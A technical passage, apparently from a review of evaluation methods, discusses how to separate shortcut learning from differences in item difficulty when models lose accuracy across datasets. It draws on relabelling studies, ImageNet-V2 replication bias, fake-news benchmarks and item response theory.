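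Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues came close to this design in *Harmful Language Datasets* (2023). They drew 1,000 texts equally from four sets: Davidson's hate-speech tweets, Davidson's offensive-language tweets, Facebook posts labelled for aggression (TRAC-1) and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. A code hid each text's origin, although tweets and Wikipedia comments may be easy to tell apart anyway. Crowdworkers relabelled the texts under five definitions, one of which covered anything hateful, offensive, toxic or abusive. The workers could differ between batches, so they were not strictly a single panel.

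Korre and colleagues also trained BERT, an early pretrained language model, on each set's original labels. The clearest gaps belong to the model trained on Davidson's offensive tweets:

| Labels used for scoring | Same-source score | Facebook score | Gap | Wikipedia score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82% | 63% | 19 | 61% | 21 |
| "Toxic" | 72% | 83% | −11 | 75% | −3 |
| Umbrella category | 76% | 84% | −8 | 74% | 2 |
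| "Offensive" | 66% | 56% | 10 | 59% | 7 |
| "Abusive" | 61% | 62% | −1 | 60% | 1 |
| "Hate speech" | 63% | 59% | 4 | 59% | 4 |

Every new definition shrinks both gaps. Under the last three, the gaps shrink because the same-source score falls. Careless labelling would have the same effect, and agreement among the workers was low, so the smaller gaps are weaker evidence than they seem. By the formula above, if a panel has error rate e in both sources, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. A panel that is wrong 20% of the time would therefore reduce a gap of 15 points to 9.

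The "toxic" and umbrella rows are harder to dismiss as random error. The Facebook score rises by about 20 points, but random errors can only pull a score above 50% down towards 50%. Possible explanations are a mismatch between the original definitions and a change in label balance, since the original labels were half positive but the new ones need not be. A relabelling study should therefore also report the new balance.

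Relabelling does not always help. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) relabelled four datasets and used the new labels for both training and testing. Cross-dataset F1 improved whenever the test set was Waseem's or Founta's, but fell on Davidson's and on the fourth dataset, HateXplain.

Using different labelling procedures for the two sources can create the problem that relabelling is meant to solve. ImageNet-V2 is a replica of the ImageNet test set, and its makers matched the share of workers who confirmed each label. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 models, and all scored lower on the replica, by roughly 6 to 14 points. Many photographs show several objects, but the standard label names only one. When Anzaku and colleagues accepted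 any valid label, the drops shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and for 78 models the difference was below 1 point. They conclude that the drop largely results from single-label scoring.

The expanded labels came from two projects, however. For the original photographs, *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) sent only 24,889 of 50,000 to human raters and kept the old label wherever a group of models all agreed with it. For the replica, *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) had people annotate all 10,000. By these labels, about 16% of the original photographs and 48% of the replica's have more than one valid answer. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) had one panel of five trained people annotate images from both sets, and estimated the shares at 30.0% and 34.4%. Accepting more answers for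 the replica's images automatically raises its score, so some of the narrowing that Anzaku and colleagues found may come from the relabelling. With labels from their single panel, Shankar and colleagues still found a consistent drop for every model.

A language model is a cheaper labeller than a human panel, but it may favour one generator's style.

### Scoring against the spread of answers

When people really disagree, even a perfect panel can't supply a single right answer. Nie and colleagues recommend comparing the model's probabilities with the shares of people who chose each answer. Their main measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and at most 1. A second group of people came within 0.07 of the first on both SNLI and MNLI. The best models of 2020 scored 0.22 on SNLI and 0.31 on MNLI, where giving all three answers equal probability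 scored 0.30. Riedler and colleagues used the same measure, and all thirteen of their models were further from the human answers on images than on text.

This score does not fully remove the effect of ambiguity. A model that is always nearly certain will match the human distribution on items where everyone agrees but be far from it on even splits, so it will still score worse on a source with more even splits. Another method is to take the share of people who chose the most popular answer and subtract the share who chose the model's answer. If people split evenly between two answers, the difference is zero whichever of the two the model chooses. Both methods need many labels per item, which is expensive.

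### Unanimous items only

An easier control is to report the gap only on items where all labellers agreed. This removes most of the contested items, but some remain, because an item on which 90% of people agree still gets five matching votes 59% of the time. The control cannot correct for different definitions, because the labellers for each source can all agree with one another while using a different definition from the other source's labellers.

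One objection is that unanimous items are also easier, so a model may get them right in both sources whatever rule it uses. They may also contain more of the cue, as the firm's routine internal notes do. Suppose the cue agrees with the label on 95% of unanimous items in the training source and 90% in the other. Model B from the earlier example (95% right where the cue agrees with the label, 55% where it does not) would then score 93% and 91% on those items. Its gap would shrink from 15 points to 2, even though it relies on the cue as much as before.

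The control tests only whether contested items explain the gap. If a gap remains among unanimous items, as it did for Riedler and colleagues, contested items can't fully explain it. If the gap disappears, the cause could be ambiguity, difficulty or the cue. Researchers who suspect a particular cue should therefore report how often it matches the label, separately for unanimous and contested items in each source. In the example, readers would then see that the cue still gives the right label on 90% of the other source's unanimous items, so the test could hardly have exposed the shortcut.

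## Harder sources: comparison with people and retrained models

Premise 3 of the argument is that the items in both sources are equally hard. Researchers can check this for a whole source by testing others on the same items, such as a group of people or a model trained on that source.

### Source drop and target drop

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, work out what a retrained model adds. They call the other source the target and compare three scores: the same-source score, the cross-source score and the score of the target-trained reference. These give three differences:

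- **Source drop**: the gap, that is, the same-source score minus the cross-source score.
- **Target drop**: the reference's score minus the cross-source score.
- **In-domain difference**: the same-source score minus the reference's score.

The reference's score cancels when the last two are added, so

source drop = target drop + in-domain difference.

In their example, a model scores 90 on its own source and 75 on source B, a drop of 15 points. A model of the same kind trained on B scores only 80 there. The in-domain difference is therefore 10 points, which suggests that B is harder, and the target drop is the remaining 5. Only those 5 points could come from a shortcut or from some other effect of training on a different source. Suppose the first model also scores 75 on source C, where a model trained on C reaches only 70. The drop is again 15 points, but the first model scores 5 points higher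 than the one trained on C.

The signs of the two drops define four scenarios:

| Scenario | Same-source | Cross-source | Reference | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Observed | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 |
| Unobserved | 70 | 85 | 90 | −15 | 5 |
| No challenge | 70 | 85 | 80 | −15 | −5 |

The unobserved case is easy to miss because the model's score rises on the new, easier source, even though a model trained there does better. A negative target drop means that the model beats one trained on the target, which seems odd at first, since training on the target ought to help. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elementary maths and tested on graduate problems, a few of which are warm-ups. It might solve the warm-ups, while a model trained only on the graduate problems might learn nothing.

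The reference could also help distinguish the two invented models that both fell from 90% to 75%. Model A fell because more of the items were hard, so retraining it on the other source might leave it near 75%. Model B relied on a cue that is useless in the other source, so retraining it there would push it towards genuine features. If it could score 85% with those features, the target drop would be 10 points. But if it could score only 75%, the target drop would be zero, and the comparison would not distinguish model B from model A.

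### Over 14,000 shifts

Calderon and colleagues measured both drops for 21 models on seven language tasks, including sentiment analysis, natural language inference, question answering and summarisation. Each task had five or six domains, such as reviews of different products or encyclopedia articles on different subjects. Each domain had enough labelled data to serve as either source or target. This gave over 14,000 shifts across models and set-ups.

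For fine-tuned models, which learned from thousands of labelled examples, the classic scenario was the most common and made up more than half of the shifts in most tasks. It would make up a third if changing the domain had no effect and the three scores fell in random order. Observed shifts, in which the model's score drops but stays above the reference, were less frequent and appeared in about half of the tasks. For few-shot models, which are language models given a few worked examples in the prompt, all four scenarios were common.

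So a fine-tuned model usually does lose something by training in the wrong domain, but the size of its gap often reflects the target's difficulty more than that loss. In five of the seven tasks, the in-domain difference explained 75% to 96% of the variation in the source drop (R², assuming a straight-line relation). Part of this relation arises because the in-domain difference is one component of the source drop. Even if the three scores varied independently and by the same amount, R² would be 25%. The two sentiment tasks, at 34% and 27%, are barely above that, and they are also where fine-tuned models lost most on average.

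Two source drops of similar size can have very different components, as results from the task of finding which features of a product a text praises or criticises show. On a subset of three domains, the largest source drop was 35 points for the best fine-tuned model and 37 for GPT-3.5, which was shown four examples. GPT-3.5's largest *target* drop was only 2.4 points, so at least 34 of its 37 points came from the in-domain difference. The fine-tuned model's target drop averaged 27 points.

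That comparison somewhat overstates how well GPT-3.5 transfers, because its reference was the same model with four examples from the target domain, too few to teach it much about that domain. Even with those examples, GPT-3.5 averaged 53, against 74 for the fine-tuned model. A small target drop can mean that the model transfers well or that the reference is weak.

When every domain serves as both source and target, the in-domain differences cancel and the two drops have the same average. The choice between them matters for a single pair of domains, or when researchers choose hard targets on purpose. Calderon and colleagues warn that much of the literature uses challenge sets as targets and reports only the source drop, which makes models look more fragile than they are.

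Their shifts were mostly changes of topic, with the same labelling procedure and label balance throughout a task, so the proportions may not carry over to datasets that different teams built for different purposes. Label balance can affect the target drop too. When Calderon and colleagues let the share of unanswerable questions vary between 5% and 40% across domains, the largest target drop of one question-answering model rose from 2.5 to 10.6 points.

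### When the reference has shortcuts of its own

The main objection to a target-trained reference is that it learns whatever predicts the labels in the target, including the target's own spurious cues. It then scores higher than any model could by doing the task properly, so the target drop overstates what the transferred model lacks.

A shortcut in the reference model can make a good detector look much worse than it is. In the ISOT corpus, for example, all the real articles come from Reuters, so a model trained on the corpus can use signs of that source as a shortcut, and it gets 99%. If a detector that could judge truth got 80% of the ISOT articles right, it would have a target drop of 19 points because of the reference model's shortcut.

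LIAR, the collection of political statements on which Verma tested the ISOT-trained models, shows some evidence of the same problem. In *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) collected 1,957 newer statements from PolitiFact, the fact-checking site that LIAR also draws on. Three annotators judged whether each statement could be checked without further context, and marked 449 as impossible to check, either because crucial context was missing, such as which senator was meant, or because the statement made no claim. RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on LIAR, classified 79.4% of the checkable statements correctly and 83.6% of the impossible ones.

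Always answering "fake" would score about as well overall as the second figure, since 85% of the new statements are on the fake side. But the model's macro F1 on the impossible statements was 71.5, and a constant answer can't exceed 50 on a two-class task, so the model did tell real from fake among statements that nobody could check from the text. GPT-4, which had no training on LIAR, changed in the opposite direction, falling from 91% on checkable statements to 71% on impossible ones. Pelrine and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa used patterns particular to the dataset. I would not call that proven, because phrasing can carry some real information about whether a claim is plausible, but these results are enough reason to distrust a LIAR-trained model as a measure of what the text supports.

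The reference can also be too low when the target has too little labelled data to train on, which is often the case. The target then looks harder than it is, which hides part of the target drop. Calderon and colleagues gave every domain in a task the same amount of training data, but existing datasets seldom match in size.

### People as the reference

People don't need thousands of labelled examples from a source, and they are unlikely to pick up its accidental regularities. If people's scores fall as much as the model's, the new items are probably harder.

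Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, made this comparison for SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They built new test sets from New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. Average human F1 fell by 0.1 points on the Times, 2.9 on Reddit and 3.0 on Amazon. The models' average F1 fell by 3.8 points on the Times, and the models were much less robust than people on two of the new sets. In the ImageNet study by Shankar and colleagues, the trained annotators' accuracy also changed little between the original photographs and the replica, while the models' accuracy dropped.

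These results make it unlikely that the new items are harder for everybody, but they don't show that the models used shortcuts. Slang and misspellings in Reddit posts may lower the score of a model trained only on tidy paragraphs while barely slowing a person down, which is a benign shift. A target-trained reference would help here, because a model trained on Reddit posts has had the chance to learn the slang.

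Human scores can also stay flat because the task is easy for people in both sources. If people answer nearly everything correctly, the items could become much harder before their scores dropped. The human ceilings that Nie and colleagues estimated for natural language inference are more informative, because people agreed less about the items in one source than in the other.

The comparison also depends on what the people are allowed to use. On political statements, a person with a search engine could do very well, while a person with only the sentence might do little better than guess. The person with only the sentence is the right comparison for a text-only model.

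### Benchmark values for case mix

Medical researchers have the same problem when a risk model does worse in a new hospital. The patients may be harder to tell apart, or the model's coefficients (the weights it gives to factors such as age and blood pressure) may be wrong for them. Ranking patients by risk is harder when they are all in their seventies than when they range in age from 20 to 90. Doctors call the make-up of a group of patients its *case mix*.

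In 2010, the epidemiologist Yvonne Vergouwe and colleagues proposed a *benchmark value* to separate the two causes. It is the score the model would get in the new population if its predicted probabilities were right. To compute it, one simulates an outcome for each new patient using the model's predicted probability, scores the model against these outcomes, and averages the score over many simulations. The difference between the old score and the benchmark is the effect of case mix. Any further drop from the benchmark to the actual score points to wrong coefficients.

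The benchmark for accuracy can be calculated without simulation. If the model gives an item probability p of being positive, and that probability is right, the model's answer is correct with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The benchmark is the average of these values across items.

The spam filter scores 98% at the firm and 88% at the university. Suppose it gives its answer a probability of 98% on four fifths of the university's messages and 70% on the rest. The benchmark is then 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 70 = 92.4%. Of the 10-point gap, 5.6 points would come from borderline messages and 4.4 from wrong probabilities. The method needs no retraining and uses the new labels only to calculate the actual score.

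The method fails for overconfident models, including many neural networks. If the filter assigns 99% confidence to every answer, its benchmark is 99% on any source, and the method attributes the entire gap to the coefficients even if every message at the university is borderline. Recalibrating the outputs on the training source may not help, because a model can be well calibrated there and overconfident elsewhere.

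A shortcut can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the filter is highly confident only when a message contains the firm's legal footer, and gives every other message a 70% probability of being spam. No message at the university has the footer, so the benchmark there is 70%. The method would attribute the fall from 98% to 70% to case mix, although the messages are borderline for the filter only because it relies on the footer. The benchmark measures how hard the items are for a model that uses these features, so it can't show whether they are the right features.

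### How much of the fall on LIAR is difficulty?

Verma's three models, trained on all of ISOT, ranked the 1,267 LIAR test statements little better than chance (a ROC-AUC of about 0.56), and all three were less accurate than always answering "real". Verma calls this the decisive test and concludes that the models have essentially no transferable ability to judge truth. But a model with no shortcut might also do badly on LIAR, so the result needs a point of comparison.

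LIAR was known to be hard from the start. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) introduced it with six grades of truth, and the best text-only model got 27.0% right, against 20.8% for always giving the most common grade. Verma merged the three falser grades into "fake" and the rest into "real". *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (Khan, Khondaker and colleagues, 2019) had already split the grades the same way, so two-class scores are available for models trained on LIAR itself.

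Classifiers score low on LIAR, where always answering "real" gives 56% accuracy. Hasan, Roy and Nafis (2025), in *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection*, trained nine kinds of classifier on the statement text. The best, a linear model that uses only word counts, reached 62.4%. They also cite 62% for Khan and colleagues' version of RoBERTa. The pretrained language models that Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned on LIAR scored between 61% and 67%.

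Neither study reports ROC-AUC for these models, so the decomposition has to use accuracy. The table pairs each ISOT-trained model with the closest LIAR-trained one. The accuracy of Verma's DistilBERT on LIAR is calculated from its recall and balanced accuracy, and the ISOT scores come from the earlier random split.

| | Linear model | Pretrained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on ISOT | 99.1% | 99.9% (DistilBERT) |
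| Trained on ISOT, tested on LIAR | 52.0% | 53.8% (DistilBERT) |
| Trained and tested on LIAR | 62.4% | 65.0% (BERT) |
| Source drop | 47.1 | 46.1 |
| In-domain difference | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Target drop | 10.4 | 11.2 |

In-domain difference accounts for about three quarters of the fall. A rough conversion to ROC-AUC gives a similar result. If the outputs for real and fake statements followed bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 62% to 67% would mean a ROC-AUC of roughly 0.66 to 0.72. The fall from almost 1 to that level is much larger than the further fall to 0.56.

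The in-domain difference reflects both low LIAR scores and ISOT scores inflated by giveaways in that corpus, so it doesn't measure difficulty alone. If the shortcut were removed from ISOT, the same-source score would fall and the difference would shrink. The 35 to 37 points therefore show that a text-only model trained on LIAR itself would be nearly as far below the ISOT score as the ISOT-trained model is, but they don't show that a shortcut had no part in the fall.

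The target drop of 10 or 11 points has several possible causes too. The linear model flagged 70% of the fake statements but also 62% of the real ones, and it would have scored 4 points higher by always answering "real", so a misplaced threshold is part of the problem. Cues specific to LIAR may inflate the reference model's score. But that model was trained on only about 10,000 statements of about 18 words each, little more than 1% as much text as ISOT contains, and more data might have raised its score. The labels also differ, since ISOT's depend on the outlet and LIAR's depend on a fact-checker's verdict about one claim.

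Most of the difficulty seems to come from information missing from the statements. GPT-4 declined to rate 69 of the LIAR test statements, including "On banning earmarks", and a member of Pelrine's team judged all 69 impossible to check. On the newer PolitiFact statements, the same version of GPT-4 scored a macro F1 of 68.8 with its best simple prompt and 78.7 when it was also given the fact-checkers' article with the verdict removed. A later version reached 90.6 with the article. These models are from 2023, but a stronger model also couldn't recover details missing from a statement, such as a senator's name.

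On the six-grade task, some of Hasan and colleagues' models got over 99% of the LIAR training items right but only about 25% of the test items. They see this as shortcut learning within LIAR too, but it is ordinary overfitting, because the test items come from the same source. The models memorised details that did not predict the label in held-out LIAR statements, whereas a spurious cue would have helped them there. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not alter any cues to check for shortcut learning.

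LIAR is therefore a poor test for ISOT's shortcut. A model trained on LIAR beats a constant answer by only 6 to 11 points, so LIAR scores can barely distinguish a model that learned Reuters house style from one that learned real but weak signs of falsehood in news articles. Both could score near chance. Verma's result shows that the ISOT-trained models are useless on LIAR, and it fits the shortcut explanation, but the construction of ISOT is stronger evidence because no publisher appears in both classes.

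Verma acknowledges that the test changes both the source and the format, from whole articles to single claims, and proposes repeating it on an outside collection of articles such as NELA-GT. That would be better, provided that a model trained on the new collection does well there and that the same publishers supply both real and fake articles. If the real and fake articles came from different publishers, that model's score could be high for the same reason that ISOT scores are.

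## Matching test items on difficulty

Comparisons with people and retrained models show how hard a source is as a whole, but not whether a model does equally well on equally hard items from both sources. To test that, researchers need a difficulty score for every item, which they can use to match or reweight the items. However, the score can be noisy, and it can depend on the suspected shortcut cue.

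### ImageNet-V2 and selection frequency

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built the replica ImageNet-V2 to check whether years of tuning on the same test photographs had inflated ImageNet scores. They collected candidate photographs from Flickr because the makers of ImageNet had used it, and kept to a similar period of upload dates. Crowdworkers saw grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a named class, such as "goldfish". An image's *selection frequency* is the share of workers who selected it. At least ten workers saw each image, and the grids included some original test images, so the same workers rated both sets.

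For the main version of the replica, Recht and colleagues chose ten candidates per class so that the distribution of selection frequencies roughly matched that of the original set. They also made two versions from images with higher selection frequencies, and removed mislabelled images from all three by hand.

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.71 | – |
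| Matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Selection frequency clearly predicts how well models do, but matching the two sets on it did not make them equally hard for the models. By interpolation, new images needed an average selection frequency of about 0.9 to be as easy as original images that averaged 0.71.

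The ranking of the models hardly changed, and the better models lost slightly less. Overfitting to the old test images should have produced the opposite pattern, so Recht and colleagues suspected that the new images were slightly harder. They illustrate this with a simple model in which each classifier has a skill s and each image a difficulty τ, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

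accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

With σ = 1, a classifier that scores 80% drops to 69% if the mean difficulty rises by half a unit. Every other classifier drops too, and their ranking stays the same. But a spurious cue that all the classifiers had learned from the same training images could produce a similar pattern, so the stable ranking doesn't show that difficulty caused the drop.

### Matching on a noisy measure

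Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a reason why matching had left the new images harder. They explain it with two piles of coins. Every coin in pile A always lands heads, and every coin in pile B is fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and picks the coins from pile B that match pile A, which are the few that landed heads all ten times (about 1 in 1,000). The chosen coins have the same perfect record as those in pile A, so no one can tell them apart from the records, but only about half of them will land heads on the next flip.

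In ImageNet-V2, ten workers' votes correspond to the ten flips. A photograph that 70% of all workers would accept can get nine votes out of ten by luck. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their images for quality, but the Flickr candidates were unfiltered, so on average a smaller share of all workers would probably accept them. A candidate with nine votes is therefore more likely than an original image with nine votes to have got that many by luck.

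Engstrom and colleagues calculate the size of this bias for a simple case. Let s be an image's true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would select it. Suppose s follows a Beta(α, β) distribution among the candidates and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution among the originals. Beta distributions are standard for quantities between 0 and 1, and adding 1 to α shifts the distribution towards higher values. If α = β = 2, for example, the average of s is 50% for the candidates and 60% for the originals.

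To match the sets, one accepts a candidate with k votes out of n with a probability proportional to how much more common k votes are among the originals than among the candidates. For these two distributions, that ratio is proportional to α + k. An image with true frequency s gets ns votes on average, so its chance of acceptance is proportional to α + ns. The ns part favours images with a high true frequency, as intended. The α part is the same for every image and admits some regardless of quality. The matched set is therefore a mixture of two distributions:

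n/(n + α + β) × (originals) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × (candidates).

With α = β = 2, the weight on the intended distribution is 10/14, or 71%, with ten workers and 40/44, or 91%, with forty. With ten workers, the matched images have the same recorded average as the originals, 60%, but their true average is 57%. Using more workers reduces this bias, but some of it remains with any finite number.

The direction of the error depends on the pool of candidates. Matching on a noisy measure leaves the true difficulty of the chosen items too close to their pool's average, so a pool of easier candidates would produce a matched set that is too easy. This also happens when researchers match two text sources on difficulty ratings that each come from a few annotators.

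Engstrom and colleagues then collected about forty new votes per image. The original images averaged 85.2% and the replica's 80.7%, although the replica had been slightly ahead in the first measurement (73% against 71%). Both figures rose, probably because the new study screened its workers and paid them more. Workers did not know which set an image came from, so better screening should not have favoured either set. The bias also appears in the first study's data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with only five votes per image, the accuracy drop grew from 12 points to 14.

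They next reweighted the replica's images to match the originals' selection frequencies, which cut the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Frequencies based on forty votes are still noisy, so they corrected for the remaining bias in two ways. The jackknife, which estimates the bias from how much the result changes when one vote at a time is left out, gave a drop of 4.6 points. Fitting smooth curves to the true frequencies and to the models' accuracy at each frequency gave 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. By this last estimate, differences in selection frequency account for about 8 of the 11.7 points.

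Some of the last 3.6 points may come from the voting too. Engstrom and colleagues did not model differences between workers, some of whom select more images than others regardless of what the images show. The original images had also passed two rounds of voting several years apart, under criteria that may have changed in between, while the new ones had passed only the later round.

The selection frequency explanation probably overlaps with Anzaku and colleagues' explanation, which is that some photographs have several valid labels. Workers may be less ready to select a photograph for one object when it shows several, so one can't add up the points that each explanation accounts for. Shankar and colleagues' trained annotators did about equally well on both sets. This is consistent with the lower selection frequencies, because a crowdworker scanning a grid of 48 pictures may pass over an image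 that a trained person would classify correctly. A low selection frequency therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a careful person would find the image hard to classify.

### Recovering a score from accuracy at each difficulty

Given a difficulty score for each item, a model's accuracy is a weighted average:

accuracy = Σ p(h) × A(h),

where p(h) is the share of items with difficulty h and A(h) is the model's accuracy on those items. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, use this to correct scores on adversarial benchmarks, which are test sets that developers deliberately fill with items that earlier models got wrong. A low score on such a benchmark may only reflect the larger share of hard items.

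Mehrbakhsh and colleagues made adversarial versions of three image collections by adding the hardest items from a held-out part of the same collection. They measured an image's difficulty as the average error of a set of earlier models on it, and divided the images into five difficulty levels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained on the harder version scored 69.1% on test items from that version. They predicted its score on the original images by weighting its accuracy at each level by that level's share of the original images. The predicted score was 76.4%, and the measured score was 76.7%.

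The method requires items of the same difficulty to be alike in both test sets. The items in this experiment met that condition because they all came from one collection. When Mehrbakhsh and colleagues also balanced the classes among the added items, the condition no longer held, and some predictions got worse. For a simple network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, the predicted score was 78.8% and the measured score was 75.0%.

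Equally hard items from two separate sources may not be alike, but researchers can test this. They take the model's accuracy at each difficulty level in the training source, weight it by the share of the other source's items at that level, and compare the predicted score with the real one. Any remaining difference is the part of the gap that measured difficulty does not explain. Both sources need enough items at every level. For example, one of the adversarial sets had no items at the easiest level, so researchers could not estimate accuracy there.

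### Item response theory

Average error is a crude measure of difficulty because it depends on which models attempted the item. An item that only strong models attempted will look easier than it is. *Item response theory*, a family of methods from educational testing, deals with this by estimating item difficulty and test-taker ability together. In machine learning, the test-takers are the models.

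The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b. The probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. Recht and colleagues' model of skill and difficulty has the same form but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. A second version multiplies θ − b, the ability minus the difficulty, by a *discrimination* a, which sets how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. A third adds a *guessing* parameter c, the chance that a very weak test-taker gets the item right.

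The extra parameters may not be worth using for matching. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted all three versions to the answers of about 100 language models on translated tests. On a set of mathematics problems in eleven languages, the average correlation between languages was about 0.5 for difficulty rankings but only about 0.1 for discrimination.

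In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fitted the Rasch model to public results on six benchmarks, each with answers from more than 4,000 language models. They sorted the items of each benchmark into ten difficulty levels, fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Fine-tuning raised scores most at levels close to the training level and sometimes lowered them at levels far from it.

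A model trained on mostly easy items can do worse on a harder source than a model trained on that source, even if neither uses a spurious cue. This inflates the target drop, because the target-trained reference was trained on more hard items. Matching test items on difficulty largely avoids the problem, since a model trained on few hard items should also do badly on the hard items from its own source.

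### Differential item functioning

Test designers also ask whether an item is harder for one group than for another *among test-takers of equal ability*. If it is, the item shows *differential item functioning*, or DIF. A vocabulary question about sailing, for example, may be harder for pupils who live inland than for equally good readers on the coast.

Raw group scores cannot show DIF. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) audits HarmBench, a test of whether language models refuse harmful requests. In its sample, 48 closed models pass 77.6% of the items on average and 33 open-weight models pass 50.7%. The closed models may be better at refusing, so the audit matches models on estimated ability and then looks for items on which the groups still differ. Such a difference is evidence that the item measures something besides refusal. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) uses the Mantel–Haenszel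 method to look for DIF between model architectures on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. This method sorts test-takers into bands by total score, compares the groups' odds of a right answer within each band, and pools the results.

The groups can also be models trained on different sources, which gives an item-by-item version of the comparison with a target-trained reference. Suppose researchers train thirty spam filters on the firm's mail and thirty on the university's, and both groups score about 90% on messages from outside both organisations. The researchers then test all the filters on a genuine staff note with the legal footer cut off. If 85% of the university-trained filters get it right and only 40% of the firm-trained ones do, the note is about 2.1 units harder for the firm-trained group under the Rasch model. If the notes with the largest differences all lack the footer, the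 footer is a likely cause.

The outside messages serve as *anchor items*, which put the two groups of filters on a common scale, so the suspected cue must not affect scores on them. If the researchers instead matched the filters on their total score for internal mail, the missing footers would lower the firm-trained filters' scores. The researchers would then compare those filters with weaker university-trained ones and miss part of the effect. Dhar and colleagues, who looked for DIF between the English and translated versions of each item, chose as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages. This choice is sensible if only some items are affected. But if a cue makes nearly every item harder by a similar amount, the items will seem stable and the cue's effect will look like lower ability.

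DIF does not prove a shortcut even when the anchors are good. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024), a paper on software for analysing tests, notes that DIF can arise when a test accidentally measures a second trait, but that not every such item is unfair. For example, university-trained filters may do better on invitations to academic conferences because they have learned what genuine ones look like, which is relevant knowledge that the firm-trained filters lack. The absence of DIF does not rule out a shortcut either, because there will be no DIF if both groups use the same shortcut.

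Someone must therefore find out what the flagged items have in common. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) has a good design for doing this with families of language models. It estimates DIF separately in two halves of the models and keeps items with large effects in both. It then pairs 250 of these items with similar items that have no such effect, and has two language models label the content of each item without knowing which items have the effect. A content feature counts only if both labellers find a difference in the same direction, the difference is at least 8 percentage points, and it recurs in at least three benchmarks. The same procedure, applied to two training sources, could reveal a cue that nobody had thought of.

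### When the difficulty measure shares the shortcut

Most difficulty scores in machine learning come from other models' errors. If those models learned the same spurious cue as the model under test, they fail on the items that contradict the cue, and the score marks those items as hard. Matching the sources on difficulty then also matches them on the share of items that contradict the cue, which removes the effect the researchers wanted to find.

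The two invented models show how badly a circular measure of difficulty can mislead. Both fall from 90% to 75%, Model A because the items are harder and Model B because cue agreement is lower. Suppose that real difficulty and cue agreement are unrelated within each source. One can then predict each model's cross-source score from its accuracy at each difficulty level, first with a sound measure of difficulty and then with a circular one derived from models that share Model B's shortcut.

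| | Prediction, sound measure | Prediction, circular measure | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (no shortcut) | 75% | 90% | 75% |
| Model B (shortcut) | 90% | 75% | 75% |

With the sound measure, difficulty explains all of Model A's gap and none of Model B's. The circular measure reverses both results. It hides Model B's shortcut and leaves 15 points of Model A's gap unexplained, even though Model A has no shortcut. Real difficulty scores would usually mix the two measures, so matching on them would remove only part of the shortcut's effect.

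Item response theory does not solve this. If every model in the sample relies on the cue, the Rasch model will assign a high difficulty to each item that contradicts the cue, and may fit the answers very well. Testing the difficulty scores on new models doesn't help much either. Kordi and colleagues tested their scores on Qwen3 models, which had not contributed to the estimates, and accuracy fell steadily from the easiest level to the hardest. The scores therefore predict which items other models will get wrong, but those models could be failing because they rely on the same cue.

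Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, measured the difficulty of test images using ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. They averaged the networks' probabilities for each image and computed the entropy of the average, which is low when the networks confidently agree and high when they are unsure or disagree. An image's *confusion score* is the mean of this entropy over the course of training, and it can be computed without the image's label. The average score was 0.36 on the CIFAR-10 test set and between 0.54 and 0.64 on three other collections with the same classes. Most of the drop in accuracy on those collections came from images with high confusion scores.

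Some images with low confusion scores were also misclassified, and these are useful for finding shortcuts. The networks confidently classified planes over the sea as ships, and dogs with pointed ears as cats. Because the networks agreed, these images counted as easy. Matching on confusion scores would therefore leave the part of a gap caused by these errors, whereas matching on error rates would remove it. Şimşek and colleagues state that predictions from confusion scores miss drops due to cues tied to a single wrong class.

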